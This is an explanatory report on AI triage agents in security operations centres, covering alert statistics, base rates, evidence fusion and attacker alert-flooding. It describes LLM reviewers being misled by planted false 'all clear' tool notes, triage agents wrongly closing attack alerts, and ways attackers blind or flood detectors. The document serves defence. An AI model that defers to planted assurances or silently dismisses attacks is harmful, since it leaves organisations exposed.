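# Autonomous AI in Security Operations Under Noisy, Conflicting and Planted Alerts

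## What does a security operations centre decide, and which decisions has AI taken over?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Computers, networks and identity systems send the SOC records of their activity, called telemetry. Software compares the telemetry with detection rules and raises an alert when activity looks suspicious. Most alerts concern harmless activity, and many organisations receive more each day than their staff can read. Security companies now sell AI agents, built on large language models, that do part of this reading.

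In a security operations centre, a person or an automated system must repeatedly decide whether an alert deserves human attention, and later whether to interfere with a computer or an account to stop an attack.

### The path of one alert

Suppose an employee's account signs in at three in the morning from a country where she has never worked. The identity system records the account, the time, the network address, the device and the result of any second check, such as a code on her phone. It forwards the record to the central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as a platform that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. The SIEM has to convert records from different products into one format before it can compare them, because one product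 labels the network address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and their clocks may run in different time zones. It can analyse only the logs it receives. In the guidance's example, an organisation that forwards logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers has a blind spot at the other two.

A detection rule then runs over the records. For this login, the rule might raise an alert when an account signs in from a country it has not used in the past 90 days. Such a rule flags a thief with a stolen password, but also an employee who is on holiday abroad or whose VPN routes traffic through another country.

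Other alerts come from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each laptop and server that records which programs start, which files they touch and which connections they open. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS. Endpoint alerts trigger a response at 86% of respondents' SOCs, and automated SIEM alerts do so at 78%.

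The alert then goes to triage, where the first decision is whether to close it as harmless or escalate it to an analyst for further investigation. Many SOCs divide this work into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes tier 1 as initial triage, tier 2 as the investigation of incidents, and tier 3 as forensics and the search for attacks that no rule has flagged. For the login, a tier-1 analyst would check whether the employee is travelling, whether she passed the second check, and what the account did next. A new rule that forwards all her mail to an outside address would be reason enough to escalate.

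The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Escalating a harmless login uses up an analyst's time, while closing an alert about a real attack can let the attack continue unseen. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review.

If the investigation confirms a theft, the SOC moves to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by disabling the account or isolating the laptop from the network. An analyst can do this by hand, or a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform can do it by running a playbook, a prewritten script of the steps to take when a specific event occurs. The Australian Signals Directorate says such a platform can automate actions such as quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. It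 also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and cut off legitimate users.

SOCs have long been cautious about letting tools act automatically. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm, which the company's SOC in Bangalore passed to its SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. The paper describes this setting as common, because most SOCs had learned from false alarms not to trust automatic decisions that could interrupt the business.

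### What an agent adds to a script

A playbook for the login alert might look up the reputation of the network address, fetch the account's last ten logins and attach both to the alert. Practitioners call this enrichment. The playbook takes the same steps whatever it finds. More elaborate automation has the same limitation. Tsegai and colleagues note that earlier systems for detecting anomalies and linking related events can process a great deal of context, but only by a fixed procedure. When the evidence leaves a question open, those systems cannot choose what to look up next.

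A triage agent is a language model with search tools, and each result influences its next query. If the foreign address belongs to a commercial privacy service, the agent may search for colleagues who use the same service. If it finds a new mail-forwarding rule, it may search the laptop's endpoint records for the program that stole the password. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) distinguish classical monitoring, which applies fixed thresholds to fixed streams of data, from agents that extend their monitoring to related users and machines and fetch more logs when a first detection warrants it. The agent can also explain its reasoning in ordinary language, so an analyst can check it and overrule the verdict.

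Because an agent chooses its searches for each alert and decides when to stop, some investigations can be less thorough than others without anybody having planned it. A script that omits a check, by contrast, omits it every time, and an engineer can find the gap by reading the script.

### Four powers

"AI in the SOC" can mean anything from a writing aid to a system that locks people out of their accounts, so we distinguish four powers that an organisation can grant to AI.

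An agent that can only summarise gathers the records around the login and writes a short account of them, and an analyst makes every decision. One that can recommend also proposes a verdict or action, such as "close: the employee is at a conference in Lisbon", and a person accepts or rejects it. An agent that can close alerts may judge the login harmless and end the investigation without approval, and nobody reads the alert unless somebody samples closed alerts later. An agent that can carry out containment can disable the account itself.

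An agent's mistakes are harder to notice when it closes alerts than when it disables accounts, even though closing an alert changes nothing on any machine. An employee whose account is wrongly disabled will call the help desk within the hour, but wrongly closing an alert about a thief's login prompts no such call. Published scales of autonomy, such as the five levels that Lazer and colleagues reproduce, grade a system as a whole and can hide this difference.

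### Measuring triage

Security staff use "positive" and "negative" for both detection and triage, which causes a good deal of confusion. In detection, a false positive is an alert without an attack, and a false negative is an attack without an alert. In triage, a positive is an escalation. If a harmless login sets off a detection rule and the agent closes the alert, the login is a false positive for the rule and a true negative for triage. Triage figures leave out attacks that never raise an alert, so they can look good even when the detection rules miss attacks.

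The table compares an imperfect triage system with two useless ones, using invented counts for 1,000 alerts, of which 20 concern real attacks.

| | Imperfect system | Closes everything | Escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated (true positives) | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Attack alerts closed (false negatives) | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmless alerts escalated (false positives) | 84 | 0 | 980 |
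| Harmless alerts closed (true negatives) | 896 | 980 | 0 |
| Precision | 16% | undefined | 2% |
| Recall | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Review load | 10% | 0% | 100% |

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that concern real attacks, here 16 of 100. Recall is the share of attack alerts that the system escalates, 16 of 20, and the false-negative rate is the share it fails to escalate, 4 of 20. Review load is the share of all alerts that goes to human analysts, 100 of 1,000.

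The system that closes every alert leaves analysts nothing to review, but it misses every attack. It is still right about 980 of 1,000 alerts, which gives it an accuracy of 98%, compared with 91.2% for the imperfect system that finds most of the attacks. So neither a lower workload for analysts nor high accuracy is evidence of good triage unless the false-negative rate is also reported. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, for example, five common agent designs sent only 8.5% to 14.0% of alerts to analysts, but each closed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts.

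### How many alerts, and how many false

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The best-known figure for false alarms comes from one interviewee, who said that 99% of the alarms their team generated were false positives. Most of these were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule matches the condition it was meant to match but the activity has a legitimate purpose. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java produces many alerts in a company that knowingly runs outdated Java. Other false alarms come from badly written rules. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture whose name contained "drop table", which is also a database command, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

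The distinction matters for automation because a more precise rule can fix the furniture problem but not the Java problem. Solving the Java problem requires knowing, or finding out, what is normal at that company.

In the same survey, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some large enterprises received more than 100,000 and had fewer than 20 analysts. One respondent found a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200. The sample was small and not random, and the survey predates triage agents, so these numbers are historical background.

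The surveys published in 2026 are larger, but companies that sell remedies for alert overload paid for most of them.

- TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey that Crogl, a seller of AI for security operations, commissioned. The average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, and investigated 37%.
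- Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, presents a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells a triage agent. The median organisation had about 100 alerts a day and the mean was close to 1,000. On average 28% went uninvestigated.
- Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) gives results from 300 security professionals whom the research firm Omdia questioned on Microsoft's behalf in June and July 2025. They put false positives at 46% of alerts and uninvestigated alerts at 42%.

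A median of 100 and an average of 4,330 are very unlikely to describe the same thing. Part of the gap arises because a few very large organisations raise the average far above the median. Another part probably comes from how practitioners count alerts. Some count every notice from every tool, while others count only what the SIEM produces after combining related notices, a difference that Alahmadi and colleagues had to explain to their respondents. VentureBeat says the average enterprise gets 10,000 alerts a day but names no source.

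Even allowing for all these doubts, analysts are short of time. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts. Prophet's lower median of 100 alerts a day, at its median investigation time of about 45 minutes, would still take 75 hours of work a day. Overloaded teams ignore some alerts. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter, and 40% had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to follow up its alerts.

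Real attacks make up a far smaller share of alerts than the false-positive estimates suggest. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. When attacks are this rare, even very accurate detectors have low precision. Organisations' own use of AI is adding more harmless alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes a review of roughly 16.9 million alerts, of which AI tools and agents had triggered about 73,000, or 0.43%. The number of these AI-triggered alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Coding agents routinely open network tunnels and read stored passwords, which can trigger rules meant to detect the start of an intrusion. The reviewers classed 94.1% of the AI-triggered alerts as noise, 5.8% as real weaknesses without an attack, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as attacks.

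### What organisations had deployed in 2026

Estimates of how widely SOCs use AI vary with what the survey asked. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow, and the other 43% use them without one, often on an individual analyst's initiative. In the Ponemon survey for Crogl, 57% of organisations with a SOC had deployed AI in it. Kohgadai reports that 40% run AI in their SOC and another 56% are testing or evaluating it. None of these figures is for triage agents alone, and Crowley's 79% includes much older kinds of machine learning.

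Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) summarises an Omdia survey of 500 professionals, conducted for Rapid7, a security vendor. In the survey, 97% reported positive outcomes from AI, though 41% worried about relying on it too much. These positive reports are weak evidence about missed attacks, because a team can't report a wrongly closed alert that it never sees.

Vendors make stronger claims. In a January 2026 article for The Hacker News, Prophet Security wrote that AI agents ensure a full investigation of every alert, and that its own product is consistently more than 98% accurate, including on real attacks. It gave no counts from which to calculate a false-negative rate. The company also conceded that the total autonomy promised in earlier marketing has not arrived. In its survey of the wider market, only 30% of AI users said that the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's at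 least 90% of the time, and 22% put the agreement between 50% and 69%.

According to Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?*, practitioners do well with AI that enriches alerts and filters out low-priority noise, but very few organisations have earned a meaningful return from autonomous decisions and response. Kaspersky sells security products and cites no survey for this. VentureBeat describes a similar division of labour, which it calls "bounded autonomy", in which agents triage and enrich alerts while people approve containment in severe cases.

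Kohgadai's figures allow a rough check against the four powers. Of the respondents, 13% limit AI to read-only triage and 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out. Another 30% let it execute low-risk actions alone, and 13% also let it execute medium-risk ones. None give it full autonomy without supervision. So 43% have automated some action, which seems to conflict with the view that automated response is rare. Both may still be true, since "low-risk" could cover little more than adding data to an alert or merging duplicates, and teams may let AI act without seeing a return on their investment.

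In the same survey, 57% require a person to review every verdict before an alert is closed. The other 43% do not, although some of them have senior analysts check a sample. These shares seem to be based only on the respondents who use AI, about 100 people, so they are a rough guide. They still suggest that a sizeable minority of the SOCs that use AI let it close at least some alerts that no analyst has read.

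## What can be concluded from rare, missing or contradictory alerts?

When an analyst or an AI agent closes an alert, they may be dismissing a real attack. How likely that is depends on how reliable the detector is, how common attacks are, what other sensors recorded, and whether the attacker could have interfered with those sensors.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they forget the base rate, the share of the whole population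 that has the disease.

In a SOC, the base rate is the share of examined activity that is malicious. Suppose an organisation records 100,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector fires on 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it raises 19.8 correct alerts a day and 999.8 false ones (1% of 99,980). The chance that any one alert is real is 19.8 in 1,019.6, or about 1.9%.

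Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With base rate b, recall R and false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless events on which the detector fires):

probability of an attack, given an alert = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Because b is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, F. Raising the detector's recall from 99% to 100% would increase the probability only from 1.9% to 2.0%, but cutting F from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 16.5%.

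Axelsson's own, harsher assumptions describe a site with a couple of dozen users that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 2 intrusions in 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and at best 2% of its alerts would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach 1 in 100,000 while still catching half or more of the intrusions, and conceded that the assumed frequencies were subjective.

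In the longer journal version, Axelsson (2000) found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people tolerate before they stop paying attention, and borrowed from research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson also gives a reason to distrust false-alarm rates measured in tests. In an evaluation for the American defence research agency DARPA, detectors caught far fewer attacks when the kind of attack was new to them, but raised no more false alarms. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not increase because the testers had changed the attacks but kept the same background traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless activity.

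The base rate also matters at triage, where it is the share of alerts, rather than events, that concern attacks. The imperfect triage system in the earlier table had a precision of 16% because 2% of its alerts concerned attacks. In the large SOC where only about 0.01% did, the same system would be right in fewer than one in 1,000 escalations.

A model's probabilities therefore need correcting before they are used in a setting with a different base rate of attacks. Elkan (2001) proves a formula for this in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It can be written in odds (the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack): multiply the model's odds by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. Suppose half of a model's training examples were attacks, so the old base-rate odds are 1, and the model gives an alert a 90% probability of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1.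 In a SOC where 2% of alerts are attacks, the corrected odds are 9 × (2/98), which is a probability of about 16%. The formula assumes that attacks look the same in both settings and that harmless activity does too, which is optimistic when a model moves from a test collection to a company whose data it wasn't trained on.

### When a second detector fires, stays silent or is offline

We can now add a second detector, such as endpoint software on the laptop behind a suspicious login. It fires on 90% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. The table covers the events on which the first detector has fired.

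| Second detector | Malicious events a day | Harmless events a day | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 17.8 | 10.0 | 64% |
| Is silent | 2.0 | 989.8 | 0.2% |
| Is offline for an unrelated reason | 19.8 | 999.8 | 1.9% |
| Is silent, but attackers disable it in 80% of attacks | 16.2 | 989.8 | 1.6% |

Agreement between two independent detectors is strong evidence. So is silence from a working detector, which cuts the probability by a factor of ten. An offline detector provides no evidence. If software records "no alert" for both working and offline detectors, it lowers the probability from 1.9% to 0.2% without justification when a detector is offline.

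In the last row, attackers disable the second detector in 80% of attacks, and the SOC cannot tell a disabled detector from a quiet one. The detector also misses a tenth of the remaining 20%, so it is silent in 82% of all attacks. It is silent for 99% of harmless events. Because silence is nearly as common in attacks as in harmless events, it barely changes the probability of an attack. An analyst therefore has to ask whether the attacker could have caused the silence before treating it as reassuring.

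Interference also makes the detector's alarms weaker evidence of an attack. The detector now fires in only 18% of attacks but still on 1% of harmless events, so when both detectors fire, the probability of an attack is 26% instead of 64%.

The SOC can recover some of this evidence if it knows which sensors are running. Many sensors send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to confirm that they are working. A lost heartbeat is neutral evidence only if the cause of the outage is unrelated to attacks. If attackers disable the sensor in 80% of attacks, and sensors drop out for harmless reasons during 1% of ordinary events, a login alert with a lost heartbeat has a 61% chance of being an attack. That is almost as strong as an alarm from the second detector.

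Axelsson also calculated the probability that no intrusion is under way when a detector is silent, and found it close to 100% whatever the detector's recall. The figure is this high almost entirely because intrusions are rare. With Axelsson's numbers, even if a detector never fired, 99.998% of the events without an alert would be harmless. An organisation can therefore learn almost nothing about whether its detectors work from a high share of harmless events among those without an alert.

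### How likely must an attack be before the SOC acts?

A 1.9% chance of an attack may justify one response and rule out another. Elkan derives the dividing line from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of an attack, C_fp the cost of acting on harmless activity, and C_fn the cost of ignoring an attack. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and ignoring the alert has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when

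p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose an ignored attack costs $500,000. Isolating a laptop that turns out to be harmless costs $2,000 in lost work, so the threshold for isolating it is a 2,000 / 502,000, or 0.4%, probability of an attack. Taking a production database offline by mistake costs $200,000, so the threshold is 200,000 / 700,000, or 28.6%. An alert from the first detector alone puts the probability at 1.9%, which is enough to isolate the laptop but not to take the database offline. If both detectors fire and nobody has interfered with them, the probability is 64%, which is enough for either action.

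Acting against something that is probably harmless can therefore be rational. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The right decision for the same SOC records depends on what the second detector's silence means. If the detector is working, the probability is 0.2%, which is below the laptop threshold, so the right decision is to leave the laptop alone. If attackers often disable the detector, the probability is 1.6%, which is above the threshold, so the right decision is to isolate the laptop.

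Elkan warns that it is easy to measure the costs in such a calculation from inconsistent baselines, and finds this mistake in a published dataset on German bank loans. The formula above treats a correct isolation as free, but the employee loses her laptop for the day whether or not there is a thief. Isolation may also come too late to prevent the loss. If it costs $2,000 in every case and prevents only half of the $500,000 loss on average, isolation is worthwhile when p × $250,000 exceeds $2,000, which doubles the threshold to 0.8%.

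A rule that compares each alert with a threshold also does not account for the combined effect of many alerts. Every alert from the first detector has more than a 0.4% chance of being malicious, so the rule would isolate about 1,020 laptops a day, roughly 1,000 of them needlessly. At $2,000 each, these mistakes would cost $2 million a day. Whether the rule saves more than that depends on how many attacks the malicious events belong to. If each event belongs to a separate attack, correctly isolating 19.8 laptops would save $9.9 million a day. If the 20 events came from two attacks, as they easily might, the rule could save at most $1 million a day and would lose money.

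The cost of one isolation would also probably rise above $2,000. A help desk that can restore 50 laptops a day would have a backlog of more than 900 after the first day, and the next employee whose laptop was isolated would wait weeks to get it back.

One alternative is to look for more evidence before acting. If the SOC isolates a laptop only when both detectors fire, needless isolations fall from 1,000 a day to 10, and the SOC misses only two more malicious events. But if attackers disable the second detector in 80% of attacks, the same policy misses 16 more. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers having the defender wait before responding to a signal. Its starting point is that acting on every signal is too expensive at a low base rate, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The defender can observe more while waiting, but an attacker who is already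 inside can also use that time.

### Combining many signals

Likelihood ratios are a convenient way to combine the dozens of signals that a real investigation may draw on. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability in an attack divided by its probability in harmless activity. The calculation starts with the base rate as odds, which in the worked example are 20 to 99,980, or about 1 to 5,000. The first detector's alert has a ratio of 99% to 1%, so it multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 50. An alarm from the second detector has a ratio of 90 and raises the odds to about 1.8 to 1, which is the 64% probability in the table. Silence from a working detector has a ratio of about 0.1, while silence from a detector that is offline for an unrelated reason has a ratio of exactly 1.

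Multiplying ratios in this way is correct only if the detectors make their mistakes independently, and detectors in a SOC often don't. A rule for logins from new countries and a rule for impossibly fast travel will both fire when an employee turns on a VPN, because both work out her location from the same network address. Suppose the second detector fires on half of the harmless events that set off the first, instead of 1% of them. When both fire, the probability of an attack is then 3.4%, but an analyst who assumed independence would still put it at 64%.

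This mistake is double counting. Naive Bayes classifiers, a common family of statistical models, make it because they treat every piece of evidence as independent within each class. Elkan notes that their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases in the right order. A SOC can still use these scores to decide which alert to read first, but it should not put them into the cost formula. Elkan recommends finding a working threshold by experiment instead.

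Another approach, Dempster-Shafer theory, was designed for sources that provide incomplete information. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed it to distinguish evenly balanced evidence from scarce evidence. For each source, an engineer divides a total weight of 1 among "attack", "harmless" and "either". If a sensor is offline for reasons unrelated to an attack, the engineer puts all its weight on "either", which leaves the result unchanged.

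Combining two sources means multiplying each weight of the first by each weight of the second and assigning each product to the outcomes that both weights allow. Suppose a login alert has 0.6 on "attack" and 0.4 on "either", while a clean malware scan has 0.5 on "harmless" and 0.5 on "either". The weights on "attack" and "harmless" multiply to 0.30, but no outcome fits both. Dempster's rule discards this product and scales the rest up to a total of 1, leaving about 0.43 on "attack", 0.29 on "harmless" and 0.29 on "either".

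The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that discarding severe contradictions gives absurd results. In a security version of his example, one tool's output translates into 99% for a stolen password and 1% for a faulty backup job, while another's translates into 99% for malware and 1% for the same faulty backup. The backup is the only explanation that both outputs support, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% and rescales the backup's weight to 100%. The incident would be classified as harmless even though each output gave 99% to an attack.

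Philippe Smets proposed a variant that keeps the discarded weight visible and treats it as a sign that the true explanation may not be on the list. This suits a SOC better because a severe contradiction between sensors often means that one is broken, an attacker has tampered with one, or nobody has thought of the right explanation yet. Each of these is a reason to escalate.

Many SOCs use a simpler method, in which the system keeps a risk score for each person or machine and raises it with every suspicious signal. One formula for the increase is the noisy-OR:

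r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The r on the right is the score before the signal, the r on the left is the score after it, and w, between 0 and 1, is the signal's weight. Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The score approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

With this formula alone, a rule that fires all day long would push half the company towards 1. Rarity weighting reduces the weight of common signals:

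w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the detector's original score for the signal, and f is the number of times a day the rule fires. If s is 0.8, a rule that fires once a day has a weight of 0.73, and one that fires 100 times a day has a weight of 0.07. Two of the rare signals bring the risk score to 0.93, while it takes 16 of the common ones to pass 0.7.

Both formulas have weaknesses. Noisy-OR can only raise a score, so a clean scan doesn't lower it, and the system has to reduce scores over time instead. Rarity weighting assumes attackers can't make a rule's alerts common, but they can by triggering the rule repeatedly.

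### How the combinations perform in a simulated company

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared several of these methods on the same data, generated by a simulator modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own infrastructure. By default, the simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services that run on 166 machines. Its 35 kinds of log record about 415,000 events a day. The simulator inserts 26 types of attack, such as one that uses a stolen session to move from a laptop into the production systems. It also inserts harmless work that resembles attacks, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. The simulator labels every event, so Canale can check which attacks each method finds.

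The main measure is recall within an alert budget, the share of attacks found before analysts have had to read ten false alarms a day. The results are averages over ten simulated companies, each run for 36 hours, with the first 12 hours used only to learn what is normal.

| How the signals are combined | False alarms a day | Recall, all alerts | Recall within 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
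| Strongest single signal | 0.9 | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of the scores | 399 | 61% | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, counting independent detectors instead of rules | 78 | 58% | 18% |
| Noisy-OR with rarity weighting | 30 | 62% | 49% |

All the methods except the first eventually find about the same share of attacks, but they differ greatly in how much an analyst has to read to find them. Counting only independent detectors as corroboration cuts false alarms from 290 to 78 a day, which suggests how many false alarms come from double counting. Knowing how often each rule fires helps more. A model that learned from labelled attacks how to combine the signals reached 59%, against 45% for rarity weighting on the same test data, but few SOCs have enough labelled attacks to train one.

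All these methods add up evidence about one person or machine at a time, while an attack often touches several. Canale therefore linked the people, devices, sessions and services that appear together in events, and passed 40% of each signal's weight on to its neighbours. Anything with more than 150 neighbours, such as a service that everybody uses, does not pass weight on. With the same attacks and signals, this propagation alone raised recall within the budget from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the infrastructure, such as employees' laptops and the production servers. It made little difference for attacks within one layer (66% against 63%). Without a limit on false alarms, the linked version raises 19 a day instead of 11.

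Linking alerts depends on knowing which account, device and person belong together. When Canale removed the device inventory, the rarity-weighted method produced 64% more false alarms because it treated an employee and her laptop as unrelated.

In the simulator, removing the logs of what programs do on the production machines cut the recall of rarity-weighted fusion from 72% to 28%. Removing traces, performance metrics and counts of calls between services, which together make up 14% of all events, had no measurable effect. The amount of data a SOC still receives is therefore a poor indicator of what it can still detect.

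The base-rate problem returns in larger companies. Canale increased the workforce and its traffic tenfold but kept the budget at ten false alarms a day. Recall within that budget fell from 62% to 32% for a version that sends severe alerts straight to analysts and fuses the rest with rarity weighting. It fell because there was ten times as much harmless activity per attack competing for the analysts' attention. Computing power was not the obstacle, since the computation needed per event barely changed.

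Ordinary business can also change how rare an alert is. A warning that someone has run a program new to the company is useful if such programs seldom appear. When the simulated staff began installing 300 new harmless programs a day, the weighting discounted that warning almost entirely, and recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

None of the risk scores is a probability. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. A perfect system would score zero, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Rarity-weighted fusion scored 0.24. Linked fusion over rules adjusted to the company's normal activity did better, at 0.10. A risk score of 0.7 therefore should not go into the cost formula as a 70% chance of an attack, and an AI agent that reads the score in an alert should not treat it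 as one.

There are good reasons to treat these results as a best case. Canale both proposed the design, in an essay, and tested it. The simulated company logs everything and, by default, has exact records of who owns which device. Its employees are far more alike than real ones, although the ranking of the methods held when Canale made the employees more varied. The company has 200 people and faces about 35 attacks a day, many times more than a real company would, so the share of false alarms is lower than it would be in practice. For the headline figures, Canale also chose each method's cut-off using the correct answers. When the cut-offs were fixed beforehand, the better fusion methods kept their recall, but each went over the budget in two to four of the seven test companies.

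New kinds of attack caused a much larger drop. Canale wrote 10 of the 26 attack types after adjusting the rules to the other 16. With the adjusted rules, linked fusion found 97% of the attacks of the older types and 30% of those of the newer types.

On real data the methods found very little. In 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had staged real intrusions, one version of fusion found the testers once within the budget, through a single alert, and the others found nothing. On records from a single computer in a DARPA exercise, no method found any of the three labelled attacks within ten false alarms a day. Neither source had the several kinds of log and the table of who owns what that linking needs. The comparison between methods is therefore more trustworthy than the recall figures, and a company with patchy logs shouldn't expect the benefit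 that linking brings in the simulator.

### When a tool wrongly reports that all is well

Language models may not hold alarms and all-clears to the same standard, although everything so far assumes that whoever weighs the evidence does. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this in code review, where models looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repair, and eleven model configurations from four vendors.

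Along with the code, the models received notes from an analysis tool about which safety checks the function contained. Some notes were true, some were false assurances that a missing check was present, and some were false alarms that a check added by the repair was missing. Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true note about the same operation in the same function, so any difference in the verdicts came from the note being false rather than from the presence of a note.

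True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. False assurances lowered the detection of vulnerable functions by 11 points for deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven further models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances in their written answers. A second round on seven new models, with the hypotheses fixed in advance, confirmed this difference between false assurances and false alarms.

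Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The most successful instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, worked on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate call before the audit, then include the notes that failed the check in the audit. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

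A triage agent may defer in the same way to other tools when they report, for example, that a file is clean or a device complies with company policy. The study did not test this, and its percentages do not apply here. Its models could have refuted every false note by reading the complete function they were given, but a SOC agent often has no such record to check. To verify a clean report from a laptop's endpoint sensor, the agent would have to confirm that the sensor was running at the time and then search a log that the laptop's user could not have altered.

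## How do attackers create false alarms, distractions and silence?

Attackers can cause many of the false alarms and gaps that make alerts hard to interpret. They can trigger detection rules on purpose, keep defenders busy elsewhere, use the same tools as administrators, delete records, or leave clues that point to someone else. These methods are older than language models, but they affect both triage agents and human analysts.

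### Alert flooding

Alert flooding means deliberately triggering many alerts to exhaust or distract defenders. In March 2001, the US government's National Infrastructure Protection Center warned administrators about a program that could overwhelm an intrusion detector with false positives. The notice, reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *NIPC Alert*, said a hacker might then exploit an unrelated weakness while the detector was disabled.

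Giovanni, who wrote the tool Stick, explains in *Fun with Packets* that it attacks "the human processes that support intrusion detection" rather than the network. Organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal load of alarms, so an attacker who can multiply the alarms leaves them with too few staff.

Stick exploited a shortcut in the detectors of the time. Two computers normally open a connection by exchanging a few short messages, called a handshake, before they send data. To save time, many detectors compared each packet with a list of known attack patterns, called signatures, without checking for a handshake. A single packet with the right pattern therefore raised an alarm even though it belonged to no connection. Giovanni reports more than 450 alarms within two seconds, with the sensor's processor at 100%.

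Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, studied a quieter variant that they called "squealing", after the pig in the logo of Snort, an open-source detector. Their unreleased tool could set off almost all of the several hundred signatures in Snort's rule files. They tested only Snort 1.6.3 but expected other detectors to have the same weakness. They thought competent administrators would recognise a Stick flood, and worried more about covert false alarms. An attacker could repeat a harmless activity until the staff marked it as a false positive, then use the same activity in a real attack.

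Giovanni and Patton's team both recommended that detectors track connections, and Snort soon did. In June 2001 its author announced a new module for this on the Snort mailing list, written partly to defeat Stick and a similar tool called Snot. Cisco's *State-Related TCP Exploits* describes the same defence, in which the detector evaluates only traffic from connections that began with a complete handshake. It advises against raising an alert for every packet outside a connection, because those alerts would quickly overload the system too. Tracking connections does not stop an attacker who opens real connections and triggers alerts through them, for example by entering wrong passwords.

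Suppose 500 alerts a day reach analysts who can read 400. If they pick alerts at random and discard the rest each evening, they have an 80% chance of reading any given alert. An attacker then floods them by triggering 2,000 more alerts a day. The analysts still read 400, but out of 2,500, so the chance falls to 16%. If an attack sets off five alerts, their chance of reading at least one falls from almost certain to 58% (1 − 0.84⁵).

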